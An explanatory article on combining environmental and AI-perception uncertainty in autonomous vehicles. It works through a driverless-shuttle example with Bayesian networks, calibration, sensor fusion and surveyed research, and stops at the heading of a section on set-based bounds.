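# Representing environmental uncertainty and AI uncertainty together in autonomous systems

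## Two kinds of uncertainty and one safety decision

An autonomous system senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a human approving each step. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and driverless shuttles. Many depend on learned components, which are parts trained on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in a camera image.

Two kinds of uncertainty affect what an autonomous system should do. Environmental uncertainty is about the world the system acts in, such as whether fog will form, whether someone is standing behind a parked van, or what the driver ahead will do next. AI uncertainty is about whether a learned component's output is correct in a given case. For example, when a pedestrian detector reports an empty path, someone may still be in it.

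Environmental uncertainty and AI uncertainty both affect a single decision, such as whether the vehicle brakes. The safety reasoner is the part of the system, or of its safety argument, that uses the stated uncertainty to decide whether an action or a claim is safe enough. It can be software that runs many times a second on the vehicle, or a group of engineers using a document to decide whether the vehicle may leave the depot. Either way, it needs both uncertainties in a form it can combine. A common representation is a format that states both and supports conclusions about safety.

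To decide how far to trust a reading of "path clear", an engineer needs to know both the detector's error rates and the conditions the vehicle operates in, including the weather, foot traffic and how often people step out in front of it. Even perfect knowledge of one does not make up for ignorance of the other. The two uncertainties also affect each other, since fog that makes a pedestrian hard for people to see also degrades the camera image. *Safe AI*, a white paper on engineering methods by Rueß and Burton (2022), describes the sources of uncertainty in AI systems as entangled. According to them, developers cannot fully specify an open environment, and sensors give only a noisy and partial view of it. Engineers often turn to machine learning because the inputs are so messy, and the learned functions then add their own errors.

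### A shuttle in a car park

A small example, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic short, makes the proposals for a common representation easier to compare. A driverless shuttle crosses a car park at 5 m/s (18 km/h). When the safety reasoner triggers a stop, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, and the shuttle then slows at 3 m/s². It travels 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m before the brakes act and 5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 4.2 m while braking, so it needs about 6.7 m to stop.

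The chance of fog is 0.2, and the chance of a pedestrian in the path is 0.05. A learned detector reports whether it has found a pedestrian and, if so, how far away. Its error rates depend on whether there is fog.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the condition | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrians the detector finds | 98% (980 of 1,000 in tests) | 80% (4 of 5 in tests) |
| False alarms when nobody is there | 2% | 10% |

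The two detection rates come from very different amounts of testing. One more miss in clear air would have lowered the rate from 98% to 97.9%, while one more miss in fog would have lowered it from 80% to 60%. Machine-learning researchers call this rate recall. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) discusses recall among other metrics and considers it a problem to judge safety requirements by such single figures, which give only a partial and indirect view of the real risk. The table also doesn't show whether people cross the car park less often in fog, so a method that needs this information has to add an assumption.

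### What the safety reasoner has to settle

Much of safety engineering starts by asking how likely harm is. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes "safe" to mean the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk to mean expected harm. Expected harm is Σ P(o) · h(o), where o ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o) is the probability of each outcome and h(o) is how bad it is. For the shuttle, the outcomes include hitting a pedestrian the detector missed and throwing a passenger forward by braking when no one is in the way. The probability of either depends on both the world and the detector, so the framework calls for quantifying the uncertainties in the system and in the environment.

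Answering that question requires probabilities, which are sometimes unavailable. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where the decision-maker knows the possible futures and their probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where she knows only the possible futures. The paper describes safety assurance as an effort to make decisions under risk wherever certainty is out of reach, and to avoid deciding without probabilities.

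Safety can also be assessed without probabilities, by asking whether harm can happen at all within stated bounds. Rueß and Burton do this for an automated emergency brake. They define the safety envelope as a set S of road states that engineers know to be safe. The task is to prove that EB(S) ⊆ S, where EB is the emergency-braking manoeuvre. This means that braking that begins inside the envelope never takes the car outside it. For the shuttle, an engineer would state how wrong the reported distance can be and how fast a pedestrian can move, then check whether any situation within those limits puts a person closer than the shuttle can stop. The answer is yes or no, and its reliability depends on whether the limits are right.

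A safety reasoner must also ask whether the safety claim still has support. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the doubt on this point assurance uncertainty. An assurance argument links a claim ("the shuttle is acceptably safe in this car park") to the evidence for it, and the doubt can attach to the evidence, to the reasoning, to the claim itself or to whether all of it still holds a year later. The paper borrows a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow to sort such doubts, and the shuttle has an instance of each:

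- At level 1 there is variation in reality, which engineers measure by its variance. Fog comes and goes.
- At level 2 there is a degree of belief p in a claim, given the evidence, and the uncertainty is 1 − p. Here belongs the statement that the detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear air, with whatever confidence interval the 1,000 tests allow.
- Level 3 concerns how complete the evidence is. Five tests in fog are thin evidence for any rate, 80% included.
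- At level 4 nobody can assume that they know the structure of the problem. The engineers split the world into clear air and fog, and perhaps low sun matters just as much.

Uncertainty at each level casts doubt on the level below it. The 98% figure depends on testing the detector in the right conditions, and choosing those conditions depends on understanding what affects the detector.

The three questions can have different answers for the same vehicle at the same time. Harm may be very unlikely but still possible within the bounds. Or the proof that harm is impossible within the bounds may be sound, but the safety claim lacks support because nobody has checked the bound on the distance error in fog. A representation that works well for one question can be useless for another, and much of the disagreement between the proposals arises because they were designed to answer different questions.

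### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

Researchers also sort uncertainty by its nature. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) explains three types using an imaginary universe that contains only two planets.

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation that more data would not remove. An observer who repeatedly records the planets' positions can estimate the probability of finding a planet in a given region. Even if she knew that probability exactly, she would not know where the planet is at a particular moment.

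Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The observer's estimated probabilities differ from the true ones, and the difference tends to shrink as she observes more. Her equations may also be slightly off because they treat lumpy planets as points. In both cases, she knows what she is missing.

Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that something relevant is missing from the model. In the imaginary universe, it is a third planet that nobody suspected until the other two strayed from their predicted paths. The term is easily confused with an ontology in computing, which is a formal vocabulary of classes, relations and axioms from which a program can draw logical conclusions. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty blurs. As a rule of thumb, they link epistemic uncertainty to the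 model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty to its correctness, and they suggest that an observer can tell the two apart by how much the new behaviour surprises her.

Aleatory uncertainty is irreducible only for a given choice of model. The two planets obey Newton's laws, so a modeller who knew their starting positions and velocities could compute every later position with no randomness. Similarly, if someone knows only that one morning in five is foggy, fog in the car park tomorrow is a matter of chance. With tonight's temperature and humidity as well, they could probably make a better forecast than a 0.2 probability.

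Both the environment and the AI have aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use weather as their example. Uncertainty about it is aleatoric (the more common spelling in machine learning) when it reflects variable conditions, and epistemic when engineers have modelled or tested those conditions inadequately. The shuttle's 0.2 involves both, because fog varies from day to day and the figure may come from one unusually dry winter. On the AI side, the detector misses some pedestrians in clear air because of sensor noise that differs from frame to frame. Under *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, an engineer could also treat that noise as aleatoric. Uncertainty about the detector's miss rate in fog is epistemic, because too few tests have been run in those conditions. Ontological uncertainty also occurs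 in both. In the environment, it could be a kind of road user nobody thought of, and in the AI, a way of failing that no test has provoked. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* accordingly classifies where an uncertainty sits in the system separately from its type.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that machine-learning researchers use the two words incoherently, and argues that this is because two labels cannot cover all the distinct quantities they want to discuss. The paper proposes starting from decisions and their losses instead. It also finds that popular information-theoretic measures can be poor estimators. These findings are a serious objection to any scheme in which a safety reasoner accepts a network's "aleatoric" and "epistemic" numbers without question. They are a weaker objection to the everyday use of the words, which is to choose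 a remedy. For example, more trials would make the 4 out of 5 estimate more reliable but would not prevent the fog.

### The operational design domain and the standards

One remedy is to limit the conditions in which the vehicle operates. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which its developers intend it to work, such as a speed limit, a type of road, or a range of weather. Gansch and Adee count narrowing the ODD as uncertainty prevention, which they would try first because it spares engineers further measures. They also expect prevention to fall short in an open environment, so the system must still tolerate some uncertainty while it runs.

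The shuttle shows one reason why. Its operator could exclude fog from the ODD and run the service only in clear air, which would remove the worst column of the table. But a person or a system would then have to recognise fog early enough to stop the service, and if another learned component did this, its mistakes would add AI uncertainty.

The relevant guidance for road vehicles comes from two documents by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by a function's insufficient specification or performance rather than by a fault. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), engineers sort the driving scenarios inside the ODD by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then work to reduce the risk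 from the hazardous ones, including those that are unknown. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI elements, including a clause on refining safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument while the vehicles are in use.

Together, the standards touch on all three questions. Unreasonable risk concerns how likely harm is, an insufficient specification may leave out a bound, and periodic re-evaluation checks whether the claim still has support.

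### What 186 studies call uncertainty

Khan and colleagues' survey, dated November 2026, gives the broadest recent picture of how engineers write about this subject. It covers cyber-physical systems, which use computers to sense and control physical processes and include power grids, factories, vehicles and robots. The team searched three databases and found 2,960 records. After removing duplicates, they used a script to discard 2,519 that fell outside a chosen list of venues or the years 2015 to 2026. They narrowed the rest to 163 studies by reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, and added 23 more by following citations forwards and backwards.

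They then assigned each study to one or more of 16 categories by what the uncertainty affects, regardless of the study's own wording. The categories' shares add up to far more than 100% because a study can belong to several.

| Category of uncertainty | Studies (of 186) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and specification | 89 | 47.8% |
| Environmental | 53 | 28.5% |
| Model (epistemic) | 53 | 28.5% |
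| Probabilistic (aleatoric) | 48 | 25.8% |
| Dynamics of the physical process | 48 | 25.8% |
| Operational or runtime context | 45 | 24.2% |
| Faults and reliability | 44 | 23.7% |
| Communication and timing | 40 | 21.5% |
| Security | 39 | 21.0% |
| Computing resources and scheduling | 24 | 12.9% |
| Data and distribution | 24 | 12.9% |
| Observability (sensing and perception) | 22 | 11.8% |
| Human interaction | 21 | 11.3% |
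| Behaviour and decisions | 17 | 9.1% |
| Deployment | 16 | 8.6% |
| Operational scenarios | 12 | 6.5% |

The top category is close to assurance uncertainty because it covers doubt about whether a system meets its safety goals when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. Environmental uncertainty seldom appears alone. Of the 53 studies that address it, 28 also address safety and specification, and 12 also address model uncertainty. The survey places uncertainty at runtime in 91 studies, during development or testing in 35, and in both phases in 59, with one study left out of the count. A common representation would therefore have to serve both the software on the vehicle and the engineers who use the document.

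The ranking shows what a particular group of researchers publishes about, not which uncertainties are most dangerous. A single journal on industrial informatics supplied 72 of the 186 studies, and the list of venues includes none of the main machine-learning or computer-vision conferences, which may well explain why perception comes twelfth. For each research question, one author coded the studies, using mostly abstracts for the types of uncertainty, and the whole team then checked the categories. The text also gives the number of studies on environmental uncertainty as 53, 54 and 55 in different places. None of this affects the broad order, but gaps of two or three studies between neighbouring rows aren't meaningful.

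The survey has no separate category for AI uncertainty. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog could fall under observability, under data and distribution if its training images were all sunny, or under model uncertainty, so the survey doesn't show how much work exists on AI uncertainty. Its categories are an attempt to organize a literature in which research communities use overlapping terms differently. For example, Khan and colleagues use "environmental uncertainty" to mean conditions outside the system's control, such as weather and traffic, while Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* uses it to mean how familiar the developers are with the place where the system will work. Similarly, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopted a classification with the heading "evidence" but renamed it "observations", because "evidence" has a different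 meaning in safety arguments. Khan and colleagues recommend a shared glossary and ask researchers to report how one uncertainty leads to another, from the environment through sensing and the model to the safety claim.

### What a single framework could unify

In its most modest sense, a "single framework" is a shared glossary. With one, the engineer who studies fog and the engineer who tests the detector can see that they are working on the same accident. They can label the 0.2 as environmental uncertainty, mostly aleatory, and the 4 out of 5 as AI uncertainty, mostly epistemic. But they can't combine the two values using labels alone.

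Using one mathematics for both uncertainties is a much stronger demand, because both must become objects of the same type, such as probabilities or sets, and a fixed rule must combine them. Khan and colleagues mention an earlier survey by Makelburg and colleagues, which found probabilistic, interval-based, fuzzy and qualitative models in use, so there are several candidates. A program can then compute an answer from the inputs without further judgement, but any information that does not fit the chosen type is lost. For instance, entering the detector's rate in fog as a plain 0.8 omits the fact that it rests on five trials.

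The remaining possibility is a shared data format, a record with agreed fields that every component can write and the safety reasoner can read. Rueß and Burton sketch something similar for their emergency brake. Its internal picture of the road holds the position and motion of each relevant object with a level of confidence, and possibly also a level of confidence that the system has classified the object correctly and that the picture contains no "ghost" objects. The same record can then hold the position of a cyclist (environment) and the reliability of the classifier (AI). The fields don't have to use the same mathematics, which makes the record easy to fill, but the format doesn't specify what the safety reasoner should do when one field holds a probability and the next an interval.

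The main proposals differ in whether they try to unify the mathematics, the vocabulary or the format used for the two kinds of uncertainty. Those that try to unify the mathematics use a single probability model, sets that must contain the truth, or belief functions, which can leave some support uncommitted. Formal ontologies provide a common vocabulary strict enough for a program to reason with, while a shared record unifies only the format.

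## The probabilistic view: one joint distribution for the world and the model

Probability can describe fog and a fallible detector in the same terms. Random variables represent whether the air is clear, whether someone is in the path, and whether the detector reports a person. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of their values, and the safety reasoner can compute the probabilities it needs from that distribution.

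The case for this approach is strong. Bayes' rule can update the distribution with any new information, such as a camera reading, a weather forecast or a warning from a software monitor, and the order of arrival makes no difference. Engineers can add as many sources as they like, as long as they can say how likely each reading is in each state of the world. The result is a probability, which can be used directly in the expected-harm formula Σ P(o) · h(o). *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) goes further, citing a textbook result that a rational agent's beliefs must be Bayesian. That result constrains how beliefs fit together and change, but it doesn't supply the starting probabilities.

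### Building the network

A joint distribution over many variables is too large to write down directly, since ten variables with two values each already have 1,024 combinations. A Bayesian network shortens the job by recording which variables directly influence which. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from a node's influences (its "parents") to the node, without ever forming a loop. Each node has a table with the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution:

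P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

*Predicting subjective rage and facial expressions in human driving* (2026) traces the idea's use in driving to work by Forbes and colleagues in 1995.

For the shuttle, an engineer would start with the environment, F, which is either fog or clear air, then add the true state of the path, H, which is with or without a person in it, and the detector's report, D. Arrows run from F and H to D because the report depends on how clear the camera's view is and whether there is a person to detect. The table for D lists the detector's error rates in each condition.

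This description leaves out the detector's internal workings. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) calls this kind of description a perception error model. It covers the statistics of missed detections and measurement noise instead of the full path from sensor to output, which is too complicated to analyse.

The arrow from F to D connects environmental uncertainty to AI uncertainty, and simulation tests support including it. In one case in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the perception system's confidence was low and came dangerously late because of heavy rain combined with a vehicle blocking part of the view.

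There is no arrow between F and H, which amounts to assuming that people cross the car park as often in fog as in clear air. The joint distribution is then P(F) · P(H) · P(D | F, H).

### What an empty report is worth

Suppose the detector reports nobody. Four situations could have produced that report.

| Situation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, pedestrian missed | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.0008 |
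| Clear air, path really empty | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.7448 |
| Fog, pedestrian missed | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Fog, path really empty | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.1710 |

Together they have a probability of 0.9186, of which 0.0028 comes from cases where a pedestrian is present. The chance that someone is in the path is therefore 0.0028 / 0.9186, or about 0.3%, down from 5% before the report.

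If we also know that there is fog, only the two fog rows remain possible, and the chance is 0.0020 / 0.1730, or about 1.2%. In clear air it is 0.0008 / 0.7456, or about 0.1%. The same report is therefore about ten times more likely to be wrong in fog. Fog is present a fifth of the time but accounts for 71% of the missed pedestrians (0.0020 of 0.0028).

The same method can incorporate a second sensor. Suppose a thermal camera finds 90% of pedestrians and raises false alarms 5% of the time, with or without fog. If it also reports nobody, and the two sensors fail independently, the odds of a pedestrian are multiplied by 0.10 / 0.95, and the chance in fog falls from 1.2% to about 0.1%. McAllister and colleagues describe this use of Bayes' rule, known as sensor fusion, as a principled way to combine lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras into an estimate more certain than any one sensor gives.

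### From a probability to a braking decision

Whether the shuttle should stop also depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 200 times as bad as stopping for no reason, and that anyone in the path is more than 6.7 m away, so stopping always prevents a collision. If the chance of a pedestrian is p, the expected harm is 200p for driving on and 1 − p for stopping. Stopping is better when p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. After an empty report, the chance of a pedestrian is 0.3% with no information about fog, 0.1% given clear air, and 1.2% given fog, so the shuttle should stop only in the last case.

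So a fog reading can change the decision, and its value can be calculated from the model. Without a fog reading, the shuttle drives on whenever the detector reports no one, and the average harm is 0.61, where one needless stop counts as 1. If the shuttle has a reading, it stops after such a report in fog but drives on in clear air, which lowers the average to 0.36. It would also stop whenever the detector reported someone, so in fog it would stop every time. An engineer could have achieved the same result without the calculation by excluding fog from the ODD.

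Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, use the same idea to decide when a car should query a slower, more capable model in the cloud. Their system generates several plausible versions of the scene from the uncertainty in perception, runs the motion planner on each, and estimates how much the plan would improve if that uncertainty were removed. A blurry object far from the car's route may be very uncertain but make no difference to the plan. Compared with querying at fixed intervals, this method halved unnecessary queries and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. They ran all the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, so the results give little evidence of how well the plausible scenes would match a real street.

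The weights in the harm formula also depend on where the vehicle is. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models the same probability of perception failure in different places. At high speed, a failure rate of one in a thousand harms safety more on open road than at an intersection, and at low speed the reverse is true. A detector's error rate alone therefore isn't enough to determine where improvement is most urgent. McAllister and colleagues point out that the probability of collision can't be the only thing to minimize, because then the vehicle would never move.

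### Giving the network's own doubt a number

The error rates in the shuttle's table come from tests run in advance, and they are the same for every foggy image. Some images are harder than others, so it would help to have a probability of error for the image the camera has just taken, but ordinary neural networks are poor at providing one.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Normally each weight ends up with a single value. A Bayesian neural network, as *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) defines it, has a prior distribution on its weights instead. The training data narrow that distribution, and a prediction averages over all the weights w that remain plausible:

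P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, w) · P(w | data) dw

Here x is the image and y is the answer, such as "pedestrian". Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes little computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, usually only during training. If engineers leave it on afterwards and run the same image through the network 50 times, they get 50 different answers. The answer depends very little on which units are active if the scores for "pedestrian" all lie near 0.1, but a great deal if they range from 0.05 to 0.9. A spread that wide usually means that the training data contained little like this image.

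The spread measures epistemic uncertainty, not the probability that someone is in the path, and it also depends on how many units the engineers chose to switch off. Gal, Hron and Kendall, in *Concrete Dropout*, note that trustworthy estimates require a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models. They propose a version of dropout that tunes the rate during training.

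An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately and then compare. Disagreement between them means much the same as the spread under dropout. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, points out that training several models makes deployment considerably more expensive. McAllister and colleagues worry instead that an ensemble's uncertainties can't necessarily be combined in a meaningful way further down a chain of components. Dropout and ensembles also share a limit, which is that networks trained on the same sunny pictures can agree and still be wrong.

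Someone has to compare these numbers with actual outcomes before they can be used as probabilities. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the images to which it gives a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian do contain one. Researchers often summarize the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies as the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

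A monitor can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the conditions that matter. In the shuttle's tests, the detector found 984 of 1,005 pedestrians, or 97.9%. A monitor that put the detector's chance of finding a pedestrian at 97.9% in all weathers would match that record exactly, but its estimate would be far too high in fog. The estimate would also be too high on average in the car park, where fog is much more common than in the tests and the expected rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%.

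*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) makes the same point with a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

Once engineers have recorded how the spread behaves, they can add it to the shuttle's Bayesian network as another node. Suppose that in fog the spread is high for 60% of missed pedestrians and for only 10% of correct empty reports. A high spread would then raise the chance of a pedestrian from 1.2% to 6.6%, and a low one would reduce it to 0.5%. This works even if the spread isn't a probability, as long as it behaves differently when the detector is wrong and the engineers have recorded enough misses to measure the difference.

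### Keeping up with a moving scene

A vehicle doesn't make one observation and stop. It carries a belief state from moment to moment, which is a distribution over the possible states of the world given everything observed so far. Each update has a prediction step, which allows for what may have changed, and a correction step, which applies the new observation. If b(s) is the current probability of state s and o is the new observation, the new belief is

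b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s) · b(s)

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to sum to one. P(s′ | s) describes how the world changes, so it holds environmental uncertainty. P(o | s′) describes the detector's errors, so it holds AI uncertainty.

In fog, the shuttle's belief that someone is in its path is 1.2% after one empty report. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody steps into an empty path before the next reading, and that anyone already there stays. The prediction step raises the belief to 2.1%, and a second empty report lowers it to 0.5%. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the second miss as independent of the first. If a dark coat caused the first miss, it will probably cause the next one a tenth of a second later.

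Belief states also let the vehicle act to gather information. McAllister and colleagues give the example of moving to get a better view, and refer to the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, which covers how to choose actions when the true state is hidden and only a belief about it is available. In such a model, slowing down has value even when it is uncertain whether anyone is there, because the shuttle can take more readings before it could reach a person.

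### From the 2017 proposal to current systems

McAllister and colleagues proposed carrying this through the whole driving pipeline, with every component accepting probability distributions and passing them on. In a typical pipeline, a perception component identifies what is around the car, a prediction component estimates where it will go, and a decision component plans the car's motion. Their example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the vehicle's path. If the perception component misses the flashing indicator and passes on a definite "not turning", the prediction component has no basis for predicting a turn. If it passes on a probability instead, the decision component can still slow the vehicle. They also had in mind the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, which happened after the perception component confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky.

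In 2017, McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on predicting a scene from uncertain perception, and they said that representing epistemic uncertainty in a form fast enough to use was an open problem. Progress since then has been partial. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, including McAllister, write that most autonomous vehicles still operate without capturing this uncertainty.

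They compared three predictors of other vehicles' movements. HAICU and Trajectron++ share the same core design, but only HAICU takes in the probabilities that an object is a car, a cyclist or something else. The third, a simple baseline, assumes that everything keeps its present velocity. All three fed the same planner, which turns each prediction into a no-go area. The area starts as an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability p, and the planner enlarges it by the size of both vehicles. If the autonomous car stays outside this area, the chance of hitting that vehicle at that moment is at most 1 − p, as long as the predicted distribution is right. They then tested the planner with each predictor in nuPlan, a driving benchmark in which the other vehicles react to the autonomous car.

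| Predictor | Score, planning 3 seconds ahead | Score, planning 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

nuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.55 isn't clear evidence that passing uncertainty along helps. HAICU was trained on another dataset that includes these probabilities, then ran on nuPlan without them, though they are the only input that distinguishes it. The two predictors also had the same expected calibration error, 0.13, on the 8-second predictions.

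The experiment does show that the shape of a predicted distribution matters to a planner that relies on it. HAICU's most likely predictions were further from the truth than those of Trajectron++ (5.70 m against 4.71 m on average), but its distributions gave a higher probability to what happened, and the car drove better. The constant-velocity baseline beat Trajectron++ at both distances, which is another reason for caution.

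Other groups train perception, prediction and planning together as one end-to-end network. *SUPER-AD* (2025) criticizes earlier planners of this kind for overlooking uncertainty in perception, and presents one that uses uncertainty about the scene when choosing a trajectory.

Another line of work leaves the driving software unchanged and adds a Bayesian network to supervise it. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023) proposed a network that estimates the current risk from the distributions produced by neural components, the outputs of monitors and relevant facts about the environment.

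Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built a small model of this kind for a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader at close range. A neural network reads speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training images for the sign the network reports, and raises a flag if they differ too much. A Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, distance from the vehicle ahead and sensor quality, and gives a probability to each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

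Without the monitor, a vehicle that was speeding because it had misread a sign was still judged most probably fully safe. With the monitor, the flag raised the probability of the critical state from 4% to 54% when the speed appeared to be within the limit, which was enough to make the vehicle fall back on simpler cruise control. In two of the eight flagged cases, the sign reader had been right, so the fallback was unnecessary. The team considers that acceptable in a system designed to be cautious. Unnecessary fallbacks could become a nuisance on the road, though, and *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) warns that measured uncertainty is often high enough to trigger countermeasures too frequently.

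*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) comes closest to using a single distribution for the world and the model. Its example is a car that parks itself. The Bayesian network, part of a larger formal ontology, has nodes for weather and light, how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios, the object detector's uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout, and how well the testing was done. As the car drives, it enters observations such as rain into the network, which returns updated confidence in the data, the model and the tests. The result helps assess both whether the safety claim still has support and how likely harm is.

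### Where the conditional probabilities come from

All of these results depend on the tables, which are the weakest part of the approach. Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't explain where they got theirs, even though different values could have produced 20% or 80% instead of 54%. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance write that domain experts typically define the first version, and that data from operation or simulation can later refine it. They derive the graph from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that could cause it. Where several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent.

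Even their data-based entry is questionable, because they measure how completely a dataset covers the relevant scenarios by the share of its samples that show them. Deleting sunny pictures would therefore raise the score without adding any foggy ones.

The probabilities can instead be estimated from counts. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) does this for a lidar-based detector at Bosch. Two experts drew a graph in which weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Whether the detector misses an object depends on reflections and on whether the object is hidden or cut off at the edge of view. The team then filled in the graph's probability tables from about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. Each entry is the number of times the detector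 missed an object in given conditions, divided by the number of times those conditions occurred. They did this separately for each 20 m by 10 m patch of road around the car.

Counts can replace the guesses only where there are enough instances. The Bosch researchers point out that rare conditions, such as the lighting in a tunnel, can be the dangerous ones and yield few instances. Some patches of their map had a miss rate of exactly zero next to patches with much higher rates, which they said needed further analysis and more data.

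The network predicted the detector's misses from the weather with about 75% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if the detector finds 75% of objects, a program that always predicts "found" would be just as accurate. The paper also calls the data used for this check test data in one place and training data in another, so it is unclear how independent the check was. The paper leaves confidence intervals for the tables to future work.

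Adding more conditions makes the shortage worse. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five levels, daylight into five, rain, snow and speed into three each, and the car's own lighting into two. If all of these were parents of the detector's node, its table would have 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,350 rows, and 20,000 recordings would average fewer than 15 per row.

Wiesbrock, who works at a Berlin testing company, considers such tables impossible to maintain for a realistic ODD. He asks engineers only for the overall frequency of each condition and for simple functions that describe how one condition depends on another, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then computes the full Bayesian network. Engineers make far fewer judgements this way, and those judgements are easier to check, but somebody still has to choose the functions.

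Defenders of the probabilistic view can reply that engineers can at least inspect a guess that is written down. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one number at a time and see whether the decision changes. For the shuttle with no fog reading, one more miss in the clear-air tests would leave the chance of a pedestrian after an empty report at 0.3%. One more miss in the fog tests would raise it to 0.52%, just over the threshold, so the shuttle should stop. The engineers now know they need more tests in fog. They can examine the missing arrow between fog and pedestrians in the same way. If people were half as common in fog, the 1.2% would fall to 0.6%, which is still high enough that the shuttle should stop.

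Varying the numbers can't reveal a cause that is missing from the graph. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) describe the Bosch team's test of the graph itself in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. A program searches new recordings for scenes with too many outcomes that are improbable according to the tables. Experts study those scenes for an explanation, such as dense traffic, and add it to the graph as a new node. They may keep the node if it reduces the number of surprising scenes. They can also use the test to remove a cause they wrongly included. The test makes the graph less of a guess, but it can only find causes that have left traces in the recordings.

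Another reply is to put a distribution, called a second-order distribution, on the uncertain probability itself. The model then accounts for how many tests support each estimate. Suppose the engineers start by treating every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 980 successes in 1,000 tests in clear air, there is a 90% chance that the detection rate there lies between about 97% and 99%. After 4 successes in 5 tests in fog, the corresponding range is 42% to 94%, which gives a range of 0.4% to 3.3% for the chance that a pedestrian is present after an empty report in fog.

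For a single decision, though, expected harm depends only on the average of that distribution. With no fog reading, the average chance of a pedestrian is 0.4%, so the shuttle keeps driving, even though there is a 27% chance that the detector is so bad in fog that stopping would be better. The width of the distribution is useful mainly to the engineers deciding what to test next.

With only five tests, the starting assumption also has a large influence on the estimate. Treating all rates as equally plausible gives an average miss rate in fog of 29%, another standard assumption gives 25%, and the raw count gives 20%. A critic can fairly ask whether any of these distributions expresses how little the engineers know, or whether they all imply more confidence than the engineers should have.

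## The set-based view: bounds that must contain the truth

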